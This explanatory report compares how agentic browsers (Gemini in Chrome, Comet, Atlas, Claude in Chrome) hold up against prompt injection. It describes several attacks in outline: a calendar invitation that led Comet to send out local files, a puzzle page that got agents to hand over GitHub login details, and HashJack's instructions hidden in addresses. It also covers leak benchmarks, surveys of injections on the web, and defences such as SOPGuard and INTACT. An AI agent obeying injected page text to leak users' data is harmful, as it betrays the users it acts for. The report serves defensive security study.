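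The critics disagree about what people should do. Gartner, a research company that advises businesses, gave the strictest advice. *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* told companies to keep these browsers off their systems because of prompt injection and other risks, such as the browsers sending sensitive data to AI companies' servers. Gartner published it in December 2025, before auto browse existed, so it did not assess the finished product. Google's response to businesses is to offer administrator controls, such as the data-loss rules in Chrome Enterprise Premium.

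The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no product to sell, made a narrower claim that month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It warned that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and advised them to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, but it did not call for a ban. OpenAI also said in December that some attacks on browsers like Atlas were likely to persist, as Nolan (2025) reported. Google comes close to agreeing, since Parker calls injection an "open challenge" and some of Chrome's layers are meant to contain a hijacked planner.

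In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In their public guidance, updated in April 2026, they recommend caution and warn most strongly against Claude in Chrome because it can run its own code inside web pages. They place Gemini in Chrome, Atlas and Comet on the riskier side, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

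Zenity's Stav Cohen advises users to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to keep it away from their main mailbox and cloud services, Notebookcheck reports. A user can do this by running auto browse in a Chrome profile signed in to few other accounts. The agent could still compare products and fill a cart, but it could not look up a receipt in the user's email or use most of the accounts that make it convenient. Google instead asks users to watch the agent and check its work before important steps.

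## The points in dispute: rival browsers, real attacks and stricter browser rules

There is less reason to keep Chrome's agent away from important accounts if it resists attacks better than its rivals do or if few people are attempting such attacks, and more reason if a browser could enforce rules that Chrome lacks.

### Chrome compared with Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome

Google has described Chrome's defences in some detail, including a critic that never reads the page and limits on the sites the agent may use. In December 2025 OpenAI said it could reduce the danger to Atlas with automated searches for new attacks, training against them and "system level safeguards", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. Google also searches for attacks automatically and trains against them. These descriptions are weak evidence of safety, because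 the rival products that researchers hijacked had defences too.

The best-documented hijack and repair involved Comet. Zenity told Perplexity on 22 October 2025 that attackers could take over the agent with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it also read private files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attackers. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one version in which Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, and another in which it gave no warning. A related attack could take over the victim's account with the password manager 1Password, according to Zenity (2026).

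Perplexity rated the file theft critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. The fix was a rule in the browser's code that barred the agent from local files, regardless of the model's output. Four days later, Zenity reported that a different form of the same address got past it. Perplexity patched that too, and on 13 February, 114 days after the first report, Zenity confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a second way round the block, again using a variant of the address. Such a rule has to cover every form an address can take.

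LayerX, a browser security company, tested whether a web page could get agents to ignore their safety training, and reported the attack to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. Its page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the last step told it to open the victim's work account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and copy and hand over login details. Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and three smaller products all handed over the login details. The test favoured the attacker because the user had asked the agent to play the game. LayerX does not give the number of attempts.

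LayerX did not test Gemini in Chrome. Chrome's gating function also runs when a page moves the agent to a new site, so it should detect that GitHub is irrelevant to solving a puzzle. But Chrome might not ask the user for permission, because code repositories may not be on its list of sensitive sites. LayerX says a single permission request before the agent copied anything from GitHub would have stopped the attack.

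Google's response to another attack, HashJack, compares badly with its rivals'. The attacker hides instructions in the address of a legitimate page, and the browser's assistant reads them. Microsoft fixed the problem in October 2025 and Perplexity in November, according to Particle.news' *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*. Google rated it low severity and marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". At the time, Gemini in Chrome could only answer questions, so a hijacked assistant could mislead the user but not click anything. Auto browse makes that rating harder to defend. However, Google patched the flaw that let extensions take over the Gemini panel within about three months.

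Its rivals' records are also mixed. Perplexity dismissed another LayerX report in October 2025 as having no security impact, according to *Open Sesame* in the newsletter aicentral. LayerX disclosed a separate flaw in Claude in Chrome in May 2026.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a common measurement. Its benchmark, SOPBench, tests whether an agent carries private data from one site to another. The user first gives the agent a task involving private information, for instance in a bank account or a mailbox. The user then gives it an ordinary task, such as replying to a post, on a second site where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal that information. The researchers built imitation pages for ten kinds of private site and five kinds of public one. They ran each of the 50 pairings three times on Atlas and three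 times on Comet with each of three models. A run counted as a leak only if the agent typed exactly the data the attacker wanted.

Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet's rate ranged from 61% to 67%, depending on the model behind it, and was highest with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few runs, differences that small mean little. Both products leaked almost every time when the second page was a form the attacker fully controlled. The true risk may be higher, because Wang and colleagues used only handwritten injections on Atlas and Comet. When they used software to refine the injections against open-source agents, the leak rates generally rose.

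The tests did not include Chrome. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in another company's browser, without Chrome's critic or origin limits. If Chrome's planner is about as vulnerable to prompt injection, the critic and origin limits would have to stop many attacks.

| Test | Gemini in Chrome | Comet | Atlas | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack | Google declined to fix it | Perplexity fixed it | Resisted | Resisted |
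| LayerX's puzzle | Not tested | Worked; Perplexity closed the report | Worked; OpenAI fixed it | Worked; Anthropic's patch failed |
| SOPBench | Not tested | Leaked in 61–67% of runs | Leaked in 66% of runs | Not tested |

Chrome is hard to rank because its column has two gaps. The University of Washington researchers stole data through Atlas but found no injection that worked on Chrome, which is some evidence in Google's favour. Zenity, however, hijacked both browsers. Chrome's published design gives a reason to expect fewer successful attacks, but this has not yet been confirmed.

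Success rates that companies measure for themselves would not settle the matter, since each company can choose its own attacks and its own definition of success. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on every product with all its defences switched on, and let the attackers adapt to each product. SOPBench would be an easy place to start, since it takes only 150 manual runs.

Atlas will not be part of any such comparison. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was moving the agent into a new ChatGPT desktop "super app" and cutting side projects, so security does not seem to have been the reason. The desktop app can browse with multiple tabs and log in to accounts.

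OpenAI also offers a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for Chrome itself, which puts a second company's agent in the same browser. Parker describes the critic and the origin limits as protections for Chrome's own agent, so Google's defences may not cover OpenAI's.

### What attackers have put on the public web

The hijackings described so far were all demonstrations by researchers. To find out what real attackers were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. It published the results in April 2026. Google first used software to pick out pages containing phrases typical of injections, such as "if you are an AI". Most of these pages were articles about prompt injection, so Google then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged to the document around it, and people checked what remained.

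Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI tools away. One was meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude, and some looked like website owners' experiments. Google did not see significant use of the stronger techniques that researchers published in 2025.

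Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It did not give absolute counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker who hijacks them.

A company that sells an agent has an interest in finding that attackers are still amateurs. But Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and published counts. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 telltale phrases. After a partly manual check, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Data from two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

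More than half of these were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them print nonsense. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content from AI companies or to expose bots, and about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information. Nine of those targeted the AI system's standing instructions, and the other four targeted other secrets.

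The T-shirt attack works only if a stranger can post on a shop's site. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 80% of the injections on their own pages. Most of the rest were in material that outsiders had submitted, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and only 220 were in comments and similar posts. But shopping had a relatively high rate of injections even among popular sites, and it is one of the main uses Google suggests for auto browse.

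Khodayari and colleagues also tried 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page. The commercial closed models followed the injections in 5 of 800 trials. Small open models did worst, following them 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. These rates are far below the leak rates in SOPBench, but the two experiments measure different things. Khodayari and colleagues used injections found on the web and models with no access to accounts. In SOPBench, researchers wrote each injection for the task, and the agent already had the private data in its history.

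Both surveys probably missed the more dangerous attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. It also contains no email or calendars, so neither search could have found an invitation like the one that hijacked Comet. A site can show an injection only to AI agents and serve the crawler a clean page. Searches for known phrases also miss disguised wording, and Khodayari and colleagues cite a Palo Alto Networks report of disguised injections in the company's own internet data.

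Attackers are experimenting, but the public web held few serious attempts to steal data in late 2025 and early 2026. This suggests that an ordinary auto browse task is unlikely to meet a competent attack. It offers little reassurance to people worth targeting individually, because a targeted attack need never appear on a public page. Google could settle much of this dispute by publishing how often Chrome's classifier flags an injection during auto browse tasks and how many users have lost data or money to such an attack.

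### Tracking where data came from

Chrome's origin limits control which sites the agent may use. SOPGuard, a defence that Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, controls where each piece of text may go.

Suppose the agent reads an order number in the user's email and an injected instruction later tells it to type that number into a review on a shop's site. When the agent reads the email, SOPGuard stores the text with a label naming the mail site's origin. If the agent summarises the email or calculates something from it, the result gets the same label. Before the agent types anything into the shop's page, the browser compares the label with the shop's origin. Because they differ, the browser stops and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

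SOPGuard reduced BrowserOS's leaks on SOPBench to zero. It also stopped leaks that occurred without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked the browser to write a summary in a text box on the page, the unprotected browser had copied the framed data every time. SOPGuard increased running time by between 2.07% and 5.79% and caused no statistically detectable reduction in completed tasks.

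Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the zero shows only that SOPGuard interrupted the leaks. A user who clicks "Approve" without reading would still lose the data.

SOPGuard also relies on a model's judgement. It compares origins by a fixed rule, but the agent's own model decides which earlier text a new sentence came from. Labelling each new sentence with every site visited so far would have avoided this, but the browser would then have interrupted the user constantly. The two stronger models that Wang and colleagues tried almost always assigned the same labels as people did. Injections designed to corrupt the labels raised the leak rate only slightly and took many more attempts to write. The researchers accept that better attacks may exist.

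This is still a narrower task than recognising an attack. They also tested five detectors that try to spot injected pages, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. One missed at most 1% of the injected pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Chrome's classifier was not in the test, but it faces the same trade-off.

When the user's mail is already in the conversation, Agent Origin Sets do not stop the agent from typing it into the shop's page. SOPGuard would help here by detecting that the text came from somewhere else.

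SOPGuard would not detect a false delivery address in a customer review, though, because the address and the order form both belong to the shop's origin and their labels match. It would miss text that steers the agent to a more expensive shirt for the same reason. SOPGuard checks text the agent types, so an attack that needs only clicks, such as deleting something, could pass. Chrome's rule on web addresses written by the model covers a different way of taking data out, which Zenity used to get files out of Comet. Using both approaches would work better than using either alone.

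*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) identifies another gap in Chrome's design. Chrome is meant to hide frames that come from unrelated sites, but an outside company's script can write material directly into a shop's page, where it carries the shop's origin. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of such third-party elements to the site itself.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time. Ordinary code then allows only the actions that the element normally supports. A link can open a page, for example, but a plain paragraph can't trigger any action, however persuasive its text. Iqbal planted attacks on 1,091 real pages. The attacks got past a conventional planner 73.1% of the time and past INTACT's planner 12.8% of the time. INTACT turned each attack that got past its planner into a request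 for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, a much smaller loss than Foerster and colleagues found when they adapted CaMeL to computer use, though the tasks were different. Iqbal assumed that the site itself is honest and did not consider attacks that span several pages.

These results weaken the argument that strict rules would make a browser agent useless. However, both SOPGuard and INTACT still ask the user for approval when the rules cannot decide. Legitimate auto browse tasks often involve moving data between sites, such as copying details from an email into a booking form, and SOPGuard would interrupt each time. An experiment is still needed in which ordinary people do a week of ordinary tasks, to measure how often the browser asks for approval and how often people refuse when the request comes from an attacker.
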